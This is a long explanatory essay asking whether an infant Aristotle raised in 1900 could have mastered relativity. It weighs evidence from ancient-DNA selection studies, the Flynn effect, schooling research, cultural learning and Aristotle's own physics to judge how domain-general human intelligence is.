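# Could an Aristotle raised in 1900 master relativity? Whether human intelligence is domain-general

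## What does the question about Aristotle ask?

Aristotle (384–322 BC) wrote on logic, biology, ethics, politics and physics. Nothing in his physics resembles the theory of relativity, which Albert Einstein published in two parts, in 1905 and 1915. The question is whether Aristotle could have mastered relativity if he had been born around 1900 and schooled like other children of that time. If so, someone with the brain of an ancient Greek could learn a physics that no Greek had imagined and no human ancestor had any use for. That would suggest that human intelligence is a broad ability to learn, which extends beyond the problems our ancestors had to solve.

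The question can be read in several ways. It could be about a baby or a grown man, about learning relativity or discovering it, and about a genius or an average Athenian. "Relativity" could also mean the special theory or the general theory, which is much harder.

### Whom to bring forward, and what to ask of him

In the infant version, a family in 1900 adopts the newborn Aristotle. He grows up with a modern language, learns arithmetic and then algebra at the usual ages, and never hears that the world consists of four elements. Only his body comes from antiquity. Popular Science's *Could A Human From 100,000 Years Ago Function Today?* describes a video about a similar case, in which an infant from the brink of civilisation has to function in modern times. The magazine concludes that we are suited to our own period more than we are superior to our ancestors, but adds that the human brain has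 developed new functions since the species emerged, including a grasp of the abstract. It therefore matters how long ago the baby was born. Aristotle lived about 2,300 years ago, a small fraction of the 100,000 years in the article's title.

The adult version is a different test, in which Aristotle arrives at fifty, say, with a finished physics of his own and no algebra. The biologist Richard Dawkins described such a visitor in his Dimbleby Lecture, which BBC1 broadcast on 12 November 1996. Dawkins (1997), in *Science, Delusion and the Appetite for Wonder*, told his audience that they could thrill Aristotle with a tutorial. He said they know more because science is cumulative and they live later, and he did not claim that they are more intelligent ("For all I know, Aristotle's the cleverest person who ever lived"). The longer text that Dawkins (1996) published under the same title gives examples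 of what the tutorial might cover: the Earth orbits the Sun, there are about a hundred chemical elements and earth, air, fire and water are not among them, species split and diverge over immense stretches of time, and the brain is not for cooling the blood. He expects that in 2,000 years, ordinary people who have read a couple of books will be able to tutor a Francis Crick or a Stephen Hawking.

This is a good statement of the view that knowledge, not brainpower, separates us from the Greeks, but Dawkins gives no evidence for it, as he acknowledges with "for all I know". The sample also consists of conclusions, which a clever listener could take in over an afternoon. Later in the lecture, he gives relativity and quantum theory as examples of things that are hard to understand. He also thinks that Aristotle, who could walk into a seminar on ethics or political philosophy and contribute, would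 be "a lost soul" in a modern science class.

If the adult Aristotle failed to learn relativity, his age, decades of contrary habits and the missing mathematics could each explain the failure, and none of them limits what he could have learned as a child. If he succeeded, hardly anyone would doubt that he could have learned it as a child too. An adult's failure is therefore weak evidence about learning ability, and an argument about that ability does better to start with the infant.

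Then there is the task. In the learning version, teachers and textbooks present relativity to Aristotle and he has to master it. In the discovery version he has to arrive at it before anyone else has it. Taken literally, the date of 1900 fits only the learning version: a child of that year was five when Einstein published the first part of the theory and fifteen when he finished the second. To run the discovery version one would have to move the birth back to around 1879, Einstein's own year. The two versions also differ in what evidence bears on them. Students learn relativity every year, while its discovery happened once, to a particular person in particular circumstances, and a "no" there might only mean that Aristotle would have worked on something else. (The Einstein test, a proposal to see whether an AI system that knows only what people knew before a discovery can make that discovery,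 belongs with the discovery version.)

One infant is enough to show that an ancient brain could master relativity, so it makes sense to pick a promising one such as Aristotle. But one can grant that a genius of the fourth century BC would have been a genius in 1925 and grant nothing about Greeks in general. For an ordinary Athenian, such as a potter's daughter, the question becomes statistical. Most people born in 1900 never learned relativity, so nobody should expect most Athenians raised then to learn it either. The comparable claim is that if a thousand Athenian infants and a thousand infants born in 1900 had the same upbringing, about as many in each group would master relativity. This is a much stronger claim than the one about Aristotle.

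### What he would have to master

Special relativity (1905) concerns observers who move relative to one another without speeding up, slowing down or turning. In his popular book *Relativity*, Einstein (1920) begins with a man who drops a stone from the window of a moving railway carriage. The man sees the stone fall in a straight line, while a pedestrian on the footpath sees it fall in a parabolic curve. Neither path is the real one, because a path exists only relative to some body, such as the carriage or the ground. The principle of relativity extends this idea to the laws of nature, which are the same for both observers.

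So far Galileo and Newton could have agreed, at least about mechanics. The new ingredient is that all such observers measure the same speed for light in empty space. If a passenger in a train that moves at 30 metres per second throws a ball forward at 10, the pedestrian sees the ball move at 40. Light does not add up in this way: the beam from the passenger's lamp has the same speed for both of them. Both can be right only if they disagree about distances and times. They will disagree about how long the carriage is, how fast its clocks run, and whether two events at opposite ends of it happened at the same moment. The rules for converting one observer's measurements into the other's are

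x′ = γ(x − vt)  and  t′ = γ(t − vx/c²),  where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here x and t are the place and time of an event for the pedestrian, x′ and t′ are the place and time of the same event for the passenger, v is the speed of the train, and c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so when the clocks on the train advance ten hours, those along the track advance twelve and a half. This is secondary-school algebra with one square root, and a short argument about light bouncing between two mirrors is enough to derive γ. The hard part is believing the result. Einstein wrote the book for readers educated to the standard of a university entrance examination, and he also asked them for "a fair amount of patience and force of will".

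General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, brings in acceleration and gravity. In the thought experiment behind it, as the magazine Standpoint retells it, someone in a closed lift on Earth feels a force holding him to the floor, and would feel the same force if the lift were far from the Earth and accelerating upwards. Einstein decided that there is no difference between the two, and came to treat gravity as geometry. Matter curves spacetime, the four-dimensional whole of space and time, and bodies in free fall follow the straightest lines that the curvature allows. The essay *Einstein’s Speed* describes the Earth as going round the Sun along "some equivalent of a 'straight line'".

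To calculate anything with this idea one has to describe curvature in four dimensions, and school algebra is no longer enough. The central equations of the theory are

R_μν − ½ g_μν R = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν,

with the curvature of spacetime on the left and the energy and momentum of matter on the right. The subscripts μ and ν each run over the four dimensions, so this one line abbreviates ten separate equations, all of them entangled with one another. Einstein, in *The Foundation of the General Theory of Relativity*, took the tools from what mathematicians then called the absolute differential calculus. He explained them from the beginning because he could not assume that every physicist knew them. He had not known them himself. In October 1912 Einstein (1912) wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had never troubled himself so much over anything, that he had until then considered the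 subtler parts of mathematics a luxury, and that beside this problem the original theory of relativity was "child's play". A friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, spared him the study of the literature and helped him in the search for the equations.

"Mastering relativity" can mean anything from following a popular book to solving Einstein's equations of 1915. For the argument about learning, it should mean being able to solve unfamiliar problems in the theory, since someone could repeat known results from memory alone. The learner need not find the theory intuitive. An article in Astronomy (2015) on how brains that evolved for survival arrived at curved spacetime acknowledges that people will never grasp such things as viscerally as they grasp "day" or "rock", but counts an intellectual grasp as enough.

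### How general is "general"?

A domain is a body of problems with its own concepts and methods, such as chess, plumbing or relativity. An ability is domain-general if it works across many domains and did not arise to serve just one of them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had no such ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, uses Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI because it outplays people at chess but cannot apply that ability to any unrelated problem.

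General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in a wide range of domains, and how wide is part of the dispute. A much-used account comes from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment and other subjects, and is also on the discussion forum LessWrong. The LessWrong page contrasts humans with animals. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver has an instinct for building dams, while a human looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. On this account, people are "not perfectly general", because they learn to walk more easily than they learn abstract calculus, although calculus is objectively easier. But they are general enough to "figure out Special Relativity" and engineer skyscrapers without being born with those abilities. Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a shorter text that makes the same point, adds cars and algebra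 as examples. Our ancestors faced no similar problems, and evolution has not had time since then to adapt us to them.

"Figure out" can mean either learn or discover. The statement is true of the species in both senses, since somebody discovered special relativity and many others have learned it. It is true of a typical person, if at all, only in the sense of learning. The statement also describes something that needs explaining. LessWrong calls the variety of human achievement in domains without instincts the "phenomenon to be explained", and notes that any definition based on how the mind manages it would already be a theory.

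People most often define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with humans, but on the Arbital account an AI system is general if it could learn domains that it "had no inkling of when it was switched on". The account also distinguishes generality from human-level performance, since a mind might be weaker than ours overall and still learn as wide a range of domains.

Universal intelligence is a far stronger property, the ability to do well in every computable environment, meaning any world whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. Humans lack it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that no unaided person can play chess as well as the best programs do. The page treats generality as a matter of degree, to be judged by how much something learns rather than how much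 it knows. In one of its examples, Alice and Beth are new to a town. Alice memorises the route to each shop. Beth studies the map and takes longer to plan each trip, but can drive anywhere. According to the page, nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, so "more general" remains a rough comparison. The Decoder reported that in December 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly accused the AI researcher Yann LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence, after LeCun had called human generality an illusion.

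### The argument in steps

With the infant, the learning version and these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The infant Aristotle had the learning ability of an infant of 1900.
2. Some infants of 1900 came to master relativity.
3. No human brain evolved for relativity.
4. So human learning ability reaches domains that are foreign both to the learner's ancestors and to evolution.

The second premise is documented. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli, born in Vienna in April 1900, published a book-length review of special and general relativity in 1921.

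The third is about as safe. A person who sprinted nonstop at 10 metres per second for eighty years would fall behind a stationary clock by roughly a millionth of a second. No ancestor could have noticed this, let alone left more children by understanding it. Why people can nonetheless understand relativity is part of an older puzzle. In 1870 Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued that selection could have given early humans a brain only a little better than an ape's, and he concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human development. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Pinker (2010) rejects Wallace's answer but keeps his question of why people can do science and mathematics, when foraging life gave them no opportunity to do either and no advantage from it. He proposes that our ancestors lived by reasoning about causes and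 by cooperating, for which they needed intuitive ideas of objects, forces, paths and places. In his view, people can extend these ideas to abstract subjects by metaphor and combine them freely.

If Pinker is right, premise 3 stands, but relativity is a little less "foreign" than the conclusion implies, because it would be new to the brain as a subject but partly familiar in its materials. Scientific American reports that Marcel Just and Robert Mason of Carnegie Mellon University scanned the brains of nine advanced physics and engineering students while they thought about physics concepts, and found activity in networks that ordinarily process such things as rhythm and sentence structure. This fits Pinker's view, but nine students are few, and an overlap in brain activity falls short of showing that one skill grew out of another. The LessWrong page raises the more general problem of judging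 how far apart two domains are. Driving a red car is not a new domain for someone who drives a blue one. Relativity is certainly further from spear-throwing than that, but nobody has a way to measure the distance.

Most of the dispute about Aristotle is over the remaining premise, premise 1, because it is a claim about the genes and early development of people long dead. It is also ambiguous, because infants of 1900 differed from one another. If it means only that Aristotle matched the average infant, it does not follow that he could have done what Pauli did. It has to mean that he was at least the equal of some infants who went on to master relativity. Given his record, that is a modest assumption, provided that whatever made him good at logic and biology would also have made him good at physics.

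Premises 2 and 3 establish much of the conclusion without Aristotle, since Pauli's brain did not evolve for relativity either. Aristotle's case helps check one rival explanation, that human brains changed between antiquity and 1900 in a way that made modern physics learnable. If an infant born before modern science could also have learned modern physics, humans had the ability more than two thousand years before they used it for that purpose.

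The premises don't support two stronger conclusions that people often draw alongside this one. The first is that every person could master relativity, given the best teachers and unlimited patience. The premises are only about some infants, so they leave this open. The second is that humans can understand every domain. Relativity serves as the example because people succeeded at it. A domain that no human could understand would have no textbooks and no experts like Pauli, so the list of human achievements would look the same whether or not such domains exist.

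## What would Aristotle owe to his birth, and what to his upbringing?

The argument depends on premise 1, that the infant Aristotle could learn as well as at least some of the infants of 1900 who went on to master relativity. The premise is false if human genes changed enough between Aristotle's time and 1900. It could also be true but show little about the brain, if people owe most of their ability to learn physics to the society that brings them up.

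Biologists who want to know whether two strains of a plant differ by nature grow both in the same soil. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, describe these common-garden experiments and point out that with humans they are neither practical nor ethical. The infant version of the Aristotle question is a common-garden experiment with a single seedling. Since nobody can run it, researchers have to compare ancient DNA with modern DNA instead. (Adoption at birth would also leave one difference that DNA cannot reveal, namely nine months in the womb of a woman with a fourth-century diet and fourth-century diseases.)

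### Eighty or ninety generations

Aristotle was born in 384 BC, 2,283 years before 1900 (there was no year 0). That is about 91 generations if a generation lasts 25 years, the figure in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*. It is about 79 if a generation lasts 29 years, as Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) assume in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*.

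Ali Akbari and the geneticist David Reich, who work together at Harvard, looked for natural selection in the genomes of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks calls their sample of ancient genomes the largest ever. A genetic variant can become more common through natural selection, but also through migration or luck. To separate selection from these other causes, the team used each person's relatedness to everyone else in the sample to predict how common a variant should be in that person's population. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If it did, and the variant kept rising or falling in frequency across times and places, they inferred that it had affected how many children people had.

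They found 479 places in the genome with an estimated probability of selection above 99 per cent. Some of the changes are large and recent. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose in frequency from about 0 to about 20 per cent in the last 4,000 years, presumably because it protected against some infection. So evolution had not stopped by Aristotle's time, and his immune system might have differed a little from those of his classmates in 1900. Hawks, who argued almost twenty years earlier that human evolution had recently accelerated, sees the result as confirmation. But the number of signals depends a good deal on sample and method. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 signals.

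Akbari and colleagues found that the variants with the strongest individual signals of selection affect immunity and inflammation unusually often, but they found no such excess for mental traits. Hundreds or thousands of variants are each slightly associated with intelligence test scores, and selection on any one of them would be too weak to detect, so researchers have to add them up to look for a trend.

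That sum is a polygenic score. Researchers first run a genome-wide association study, in which they compare the DNA of a very large number of living people with some trait, such as height or a test result, and estimate how much each variant goes with it. Then they compute, for any person whose DNA they have,

score = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_M G_M,

where G is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and w is its estimated effect. Suppose there are three variants, with effects of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Someone with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. The score needs only DNA, so one can compute it for a skeleton.

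Akbari and colleagues found that the score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years, give or take 0.12. (A standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average; on IQ tests it is 15 points.) The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, which introduces an interview with Reich, gives a looser figure than the paper, "roughly a full standard deviation" for cognitive performance, and places most of the rise between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago.

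If the score had risen at a steady pace, it would have gone up by 0.17 standard deviations between Aristotle's birth in 384 BC and 1900. The score is a poor predictor of IQ. If it accounted for, say, a tenth of the variance in IQ, the expected gain would be 0.8 points. If it predicted IQ perfectly, the gain would be 2.5 points.

But according to Akbari and colleagues, selection before about 2,000 years ago produced most of the rise, and the trend approaches zero afterwards. Aristotle was born a little over 2,400 years ago, near the end of the rise. Even if the entire 0.74 had come at a steady pace between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, only about 0.15 would have come after his birth. Selection can also lower the score for schooling, as it did in Iceland in the last century.

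For Aristotle himself, differences of this size hardly matter, because children in the same village differ by far more. They matter somewhat more for the potter's daughter and the thousand Athenian infants. A small gap between two averages has a larger proportional effect on the number of people far above the average. Suppose, for illustration, that mastering relativity takes an ability at least two standard deviations above the average of 1900. Then 23 in a thousand infants of 1900 have it. The number for Athens is 15 if the Athenian average was 0.17 standard deviations lower, and 20 if it was 0.05 lower.

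### Why polygenic scores are weak evidence about ancient people

Geneticists have been wrong about selection on human traits before. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* recounts how researchers thought they had found selection on height in Europe, then learned in 2019 that stratification explained all or nearly all of the evidence. Stratification means that groups with different ancestry also differ in other ways, such as diet, so researchers can wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to genetic variants common in one group. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, which drew on more than 1,600 ancient genomes, likewise links the height difference between northern and southern Europe to ancestry from steppe herders rather than to selection.

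Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry, which made an overwhelmingly significant trend in height disappear. For years of schooling, they also repeated the test using genetic effects estimated in East Asia, where the pattern of ancestry is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and using effects estimated within families. The schooling trend remained in both tests, though only weakly in the family data, where samples are small. So stratification probably doesn't fully explain it.

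A score can be free of that error and still miss much of the genetic variation that mattered in ancient people. A study of living people can only estimate the effects of variants that living people carry. *Polygenic score accuracy in ancient samples* (Carlson, Rice and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes this limitation, which means the score omits any variant that made a difference in Athens but has since died out. Geneticists also haven't found all the variants that matter today, and Kleman and colleagues warn that the undiscovered ones need not follow the pattern of the known ones. They simulated two populations separated for 1,000 generations, more than ten times the interval in question, and found that the divergence in variant frequencies did not predict the difference in average genetic value for the trait. One population had more of the helpful variants at some places in the genome and fewer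 at others, so the differences could cancel.

It is also unclear what the score measures. Intelligence tests, income and years of schooling did not exist for most of the period of selection, as Akbari and colleagues acknowledge. The variants linked to higher test results overlap heavily with those linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The score for brain volume showed no trend. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* split a cognitive score in two for 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. The part from DNA regions linked to language stayed flat over about 18,000 years, while the part for general cognition rose.

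The environment matters too. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, an earlier study of ancient DNA, acknowledges that research on the genetics of intelligence measures performance by the standards of Western education. A variant that helps a child sit still in a classroom may not have helped a shepherd. Even today, *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection* notes, some polygenic scores predict well in one group and badly in another of the same ancestry.

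This objection is serious if the scores are used to judge how clever the Greeks were. It matters less for the thought experiment, which places ancient genes in a twentieth-century classroom, because effects measured in people who went to school would roughly apply there. The missing variants are still a problem. The DNA therefore gives no reason to think that infants of 384 BC were much worse learners than infants of 1900, which is all Premise 1 requires, though it can't show that the two groups were equal.

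### What a century did to test scores

Upbringing can change test results far faster than selection changes genes. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn drew attention to the rise in intelligence test scores from one generation to the next, now known as the Flynn effect. People rarely notice it in their own scores because publishers keep resetting the average to 100.

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. They found that full-scale IQ rose by 0.28 points a year. Scores rose fastest, by 0.41 points a year, on fluid tests, which ask people to solve unfamiliar problems such as completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on crystallised tests, which draw on acquired knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 0.21 points a year. This difference is surprising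 if one thinks schools mainly teach facts.

At 0.28 points a year, the Flynn effect adds 28 points in a century. The rise that Akbari and colleagues found in the genetic score amounts to 11 points in ten thousand years, even if we generously treat that score as a test result. The Flynn effect was about 250 times as fast, and three or four generations are far too few for genes to have caused it. The University of Vienna's *Changing intelligence test performance* reports that gains in Europe were smaller during the Second World War, which also suggests that living conditions matter. It also reports that gains have slowed in recent decades.

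Part of the 28-point rise must reflect something other than a greater ability to learn hard things. By the standards of 2013, an average adult of 1925 would have had an IQ of about 75, not far above the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser as saying that, by later standards, nearly a quarter of American children in 1932 would have appeared "deficient". Yet these generations were the first to learn relativity from textbooks. Pauli was born in 1900, Werner Heisenberg in 1901 and Paul Dirac in 1902, and their contemporaries ran railways and hospitals.

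One technical reason to expect this is that a test may not measure the same thing in different decades. If schoolchildren start practising puzzles, a puzzle that once required ingenuity becomes routine. In *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a team at the University of Vienna analysed more than 3,000 changes in test scores up to 2025 and split them by type of ability. The annual change ranged from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30. The team also found that the tests are not fully comparable over time, which they say limits what anyone can conclude from the trends.

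Flynn proposed an explanation in *What Is Intelligence?* (2007). Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a person today answers that both are mammals. Flynn suggested that an American of 1900 would more likely have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The second answer earns fewer points, though it shows no lack of intelligence. On Flynn's account, people learned to see the world through "scientific spectacles", sorting things into abstract classes and reasoning about hypothetical cases. School is the obvious place to learn this.

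People who stay longer at school do better on intelligence tests, but this could be because people who do well on the tests stay at school. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines studies that get round this problem in three ways. Some studies tested people early, tested them again after they had received different amounts of schooling, and compared those whose early scores were the same. Others used laws that raised the school-leaving age, which gave the first children affected an extra year of school that they did not choose. The rest used the cut-off date for starting school. Children born a week apart, on either side of that date, are a school year apart, so a jump in scores at the cut-off must come from school rather than age.

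Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, and found that an additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. The effect lasted into later life and appeared in every broad category of ability studied. The yearly gain can't be multiplied by twelve to get the effect of a whole school career, since most of the evidence is about one year more or less for people who went to school anyway. Estimating the difference between some schooling and none requires evidence from people who never went.

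### Luria's interviews in Uzbekistan

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria travelled to remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the state was collectivising farms and opening schools. Some villagers had never learned to read, while their neighbours had had a year or two of instruction. He published the results decades later, in a book that came out in English in 1976 as *Cognitive Development*.

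In one task he showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which did not belong. The expected answer is the log, because the others are tools. Many peasants insisted that all four belonged together, since a saw and a hatchet are useless without wood. Of 26 illiterate peasants, 21 sorted things by practical situation and only one consistently sorted by category. All twelve young people with a year or two of schooling sorted by category.

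Luria also posed syllogisms. He told people that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. They typically replied that they had never been there and could not know, and that he should ask somebody who had. They did much better with syllogisms about familiar matters, such as whether cotton grows in a cold, damp place. Luria concluded that abstract reasoning is a product of social history, and that schooling and collective work had changed how people think.

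The comparison has weaknesses. The groups were small, and they differed in age, literacy and role in the new farms as well as in schooling, so one can't tell which of these made the difference. The interviewers were educated outsiders who came during a violent political campaign, and they expected to find that the revolution had improved people's thinking.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, many of whom learn a local script at home without attending school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that knowing the script made little general difference to how people did on sorting and logic tasks, while schooling mainly helped them explain their answers. This counts against the idea that reading by itself transforms the mind.

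Scribner also argued that the villagers' replies were themselves logical. Someone who says "I have not been there, so I cannot say" is reasoning validly from his own premise, that one should speak only of what one has seen. He declines to accept a stranger's premise for the sake of argument. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested this idea in Brazil in 2005 and found that unschooled adults reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the researchers set the story on another planet, where personal experience obviously could not help.

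So Luria's interviews are fairly good evidence that unschooled people often don't reason abstractly when a visitor asks them to, but poor evidence that they can't. The young people who sorted by category had needed only a year or two of school, which would be remarkable if they had lacked the ability altogether. This supports the view that an Aristotle raised from infancy in 1900 could master relativity. The adult Aristotle, who wrote the first systematic theory of the syllogism and classified animals by kind, already had Flynn's spectacles. He lacked something more specific, which he would have had to get from other people.

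### Children, apes and inherited culture

In a 2007 study in *Science*, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues argued that this dependence on other people is central to human intelligence. They gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward under moving cups, judging which of two amounts is larger, or choosing a tool that works. Others were social, such as following a pointing finger or learning to open a tube by watching someone else do it.

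The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children got 74 per cent and the two ape species between 33 and 36 per cent. If humans were simply cleverer all round, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. The researchers concluded that young humans differ from apes first of all in skills for learning from others, and that the rest of human cognition develops with the help of those skills.

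The primatologists Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair because the children interacted with a member of their own species and had a parent close by, while the apes had to read the gestures of another species. The objection applies mainly to the social tasks, where it could explain some of the gap. It doesn't undermine the result on the physical tasks, where humans had shown no great advantage by the age of two and a half.

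Tomasello had set out the larger theory in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999). Culture works like a ratchet because children copy faithfully, so each generation keeps the improvements of the last and can add to them. He expects that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think, as an adult, much like other great apes.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects cases of the same dependence in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and lived partly on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely, but the explorers had learned only part of the procedure. They ate plenty of it, grew weaker and died. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha and a strong incentive to work out the rest, but nobody works out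 such a procedure in a few weeks. Henrich thinks people survive, and invent, mostly by drawing on what earlier people worked out.

Culture could also change far more than genes could between Aristotle's time and 1900. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compared 573 measured rates of change in human technology with 283 rates of biological change in animals, and found that culture changes faster per generation over every timespan examined.

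In physics, much of what Aristotle would owe to his upbringing is notation. Euclid, writing a few decades after Aristotle's death, proved that if you cut a line in two, the square on the whole line equals the squares on the two pieces plus twice the rectangle that the pieces form. A schoolchild of 1914 wrote (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² and could use it in a longer calculation without thinking about squares. The formula for γ takes a few lines of such algebra to derive. In Euclid's style it would take pages of geometry, and the ten equations of general relativity would be nearly impossible to work with. An infant adopted in 1900 would learn this notation by the age of fourteen, without having to invent it.

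### Whose ability is it?

The argument's conclusion is about how far "human learning ability" reaches. If Tomasello and Henrich are right, that phrase is ambiguous. It could mean what each infant is born with, or what a person can do with a language, twelve years of school, a library and algebra. Aristotle in Athens and Aristotle in Vienna would have the same brain, but only the one in Vienna could learn relativity. On this view, the generality belongs to a person within a culture rather than to the brain alone.

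But a culture can only teach a brain that can absorb it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and for nine months treated her like their baby son, Donald. Gua did as well as Donald or better on many early tasks, and responded to a good number of spoken commands. She did not learn to speak, and no school could have taught her algebra. If the genetic evidence is any guide, an infant from ancient Greece raised in 1900 would have learned algebra at about the usual age. Similarly, Japanese physicists learned relativity within a few years of its publication, although their grandparents had grown up with hardly any European physics.

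This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that culture alone explains human intellectual ability. It doesn't fully restore the original conclusion, because the infant might be born with something narrower than a general ability to learn, such as a talent for imitation, language and trust in teachers that happens to give access to everything other people have worked out. Henrich would add that this talent is an adaptation, since genes that made people better at learning from others spread once there was something worth learning.

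Imitation alone is not enough to master relativity, however, because mastery includes solving unfamiliar problems. Culture can supply the concepts and notation, but the student still has to see that they apply to a new problem. Somebody also had to invent the notation, usually in small steps and without a teacher who already knew the answer.

An infant born in 384 BC could therefore probably have learned relativity if raised in a society that already had the theory and the means to teach it. It is harder to say what he would have needed to discover it. Einstein, with his gifts and a modern education, still needed Grossmann's help with mathematics that other people had developed over the previous half-century. An Aristotle born in 1879 would also have needed access to that education, mathematics and help, and no measurement of his genes or schooling could tell us whether he would have used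 them to discover relativity.

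## What does the history of science show about learning new domains?

The argument about Aristotle assumes that whatever made him good at logic and biology would also have made him good at physics. He wrote about physics himself, which gives us some direct evidence. Most people know only his claim that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and they take it for a blunder he could have avoided by dropping two stones.

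### Aristotle's law of fall

Aristotle, in *On the Heavens*, wrote that if one weight is twice another, it takes half as long to cover the same distance. In the *Physics* he brings in the medium: if air is twice as thin as water, a body gets through it in half the time. Put together, in a notation he did not have, this makes the speed of a falling body

v = cW/ρ,

where W is the body's weight, ρ is the density of the medium, and c depends on the body's shape.

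The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2013), in *Aristotle's Physics*, argues that this is a good account of how things fall through air and water, which is where nearly everything on Earth falls. In Newtonian physics, gravity pulls a falling body down and the medium resists with a force Cρv², where C depends on size and shape. (The medium also buoys the body up a little, which one can ignore for a stone in air.) The resistance grows as the body speeds up, until it equals the weight. From then on the body falls at a constant speed,

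v = √(W/(Cρ)).

Suppose two balls have the same size and shape, but one is four times as heavy, and the lighter one settles at 20 metres per second in air. The formula gives 40 metres per second for the heavier ball, because the square root of four is two. Aristotle is right that the heavier ball falls faster, but his proportion overestimates its speed at 80 metres per second.

Dropping the balls by hand would not show even the part Aristotle got right, because from a height of two metres neither ball gets near its final speed, and the heavy one lands only about four thousandths of a second ahead. According to Aristotle, it should take a quarter of the time. Philoponus, a sixth-century commentator, objected that a lead ball does not land in half the time of one half its weight. The heavy ball would have to fall about 190 metres to come within 5 per cent of its final speed, and few Greeks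 had a chance to watch such a fall. Metal sinking in water reaches a steady speed almost at once, and Rovelli thinks Aristotle mostly observed steady falls like this.

Rovelli also makes a bolder claim, that Aristotle's physics approximates Newton's in the same technical sense in which Newton's approximates Einstein's. This is too generous. Newton's figures come as close as one likes to Einstein's when speeds are low and gravity is weak. Aristotle's are out by a factor of two for the balls in the example, and by a factor of ten if one ball weighs a hundred times as much as the other. Rovelli reads him as committed only to the view that speed rises with weight and falls with density, but the sentence about half the time is explicit. (The proportion to weight does hold for a grain of sand sinking in honey, where the resistance grows with the speed and not with its square. There, however, the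 speed depends on how sticky the honey is, and hardly on its density.)

Aristotle's reasoning tells us more about what he could have learned than his accuracy does, and the best example is his argument about falling bodies in a void. In the *Physics*, he argues that a heavy body falls faster because it cleaves the medium with more force. A void has no medium to cleave, so all bodies would fall through it at the same speed. Galileo later taught the same conclusion, and an astronaut demonstrated it on the Moon in 1971 with a hammer and a feather. Aristotle thought it so absurd that he took it as proof that there is no void. In 1905, Einstein accepted a similarly strange conclusion from his own reasoning, that observers in relative motion must disagree about which events happen at the same moment.

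Aristotle could also reason well from observation. Rovelli describes Aristotle's evidence that the Earth is round: its shadow on the Moon during a lunar eclipse always has a circular edge. A disc would cast a circular shadow only when lit from some directions, but eclipses happen at different hours of the night, when the Sun lights the Earth from different directions.

So he could follow an assumption to its consequences, even in cases that nobody could observe, and learning relativity takes a lot of that. The evidence about his mathematics is less encouraging. Rovelli considers the lack of mathematics the main weakness of Aristotle's physics. Greek mathematics was primitive by modern standards, but Aristotle used little even of what there was. He rarely calculated anything, although he spent about twenty years in Plato's Academy, where Eudoxus worked out a geometrical model of the planets'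 motions. He may have had no gift for mathematics, or he may have thought that numbers were irrelevant to why things move. If he had no gift for it, he might have managed special relativity as a schoolboy in 1914 but failed to learn the ten equations of the general theory.

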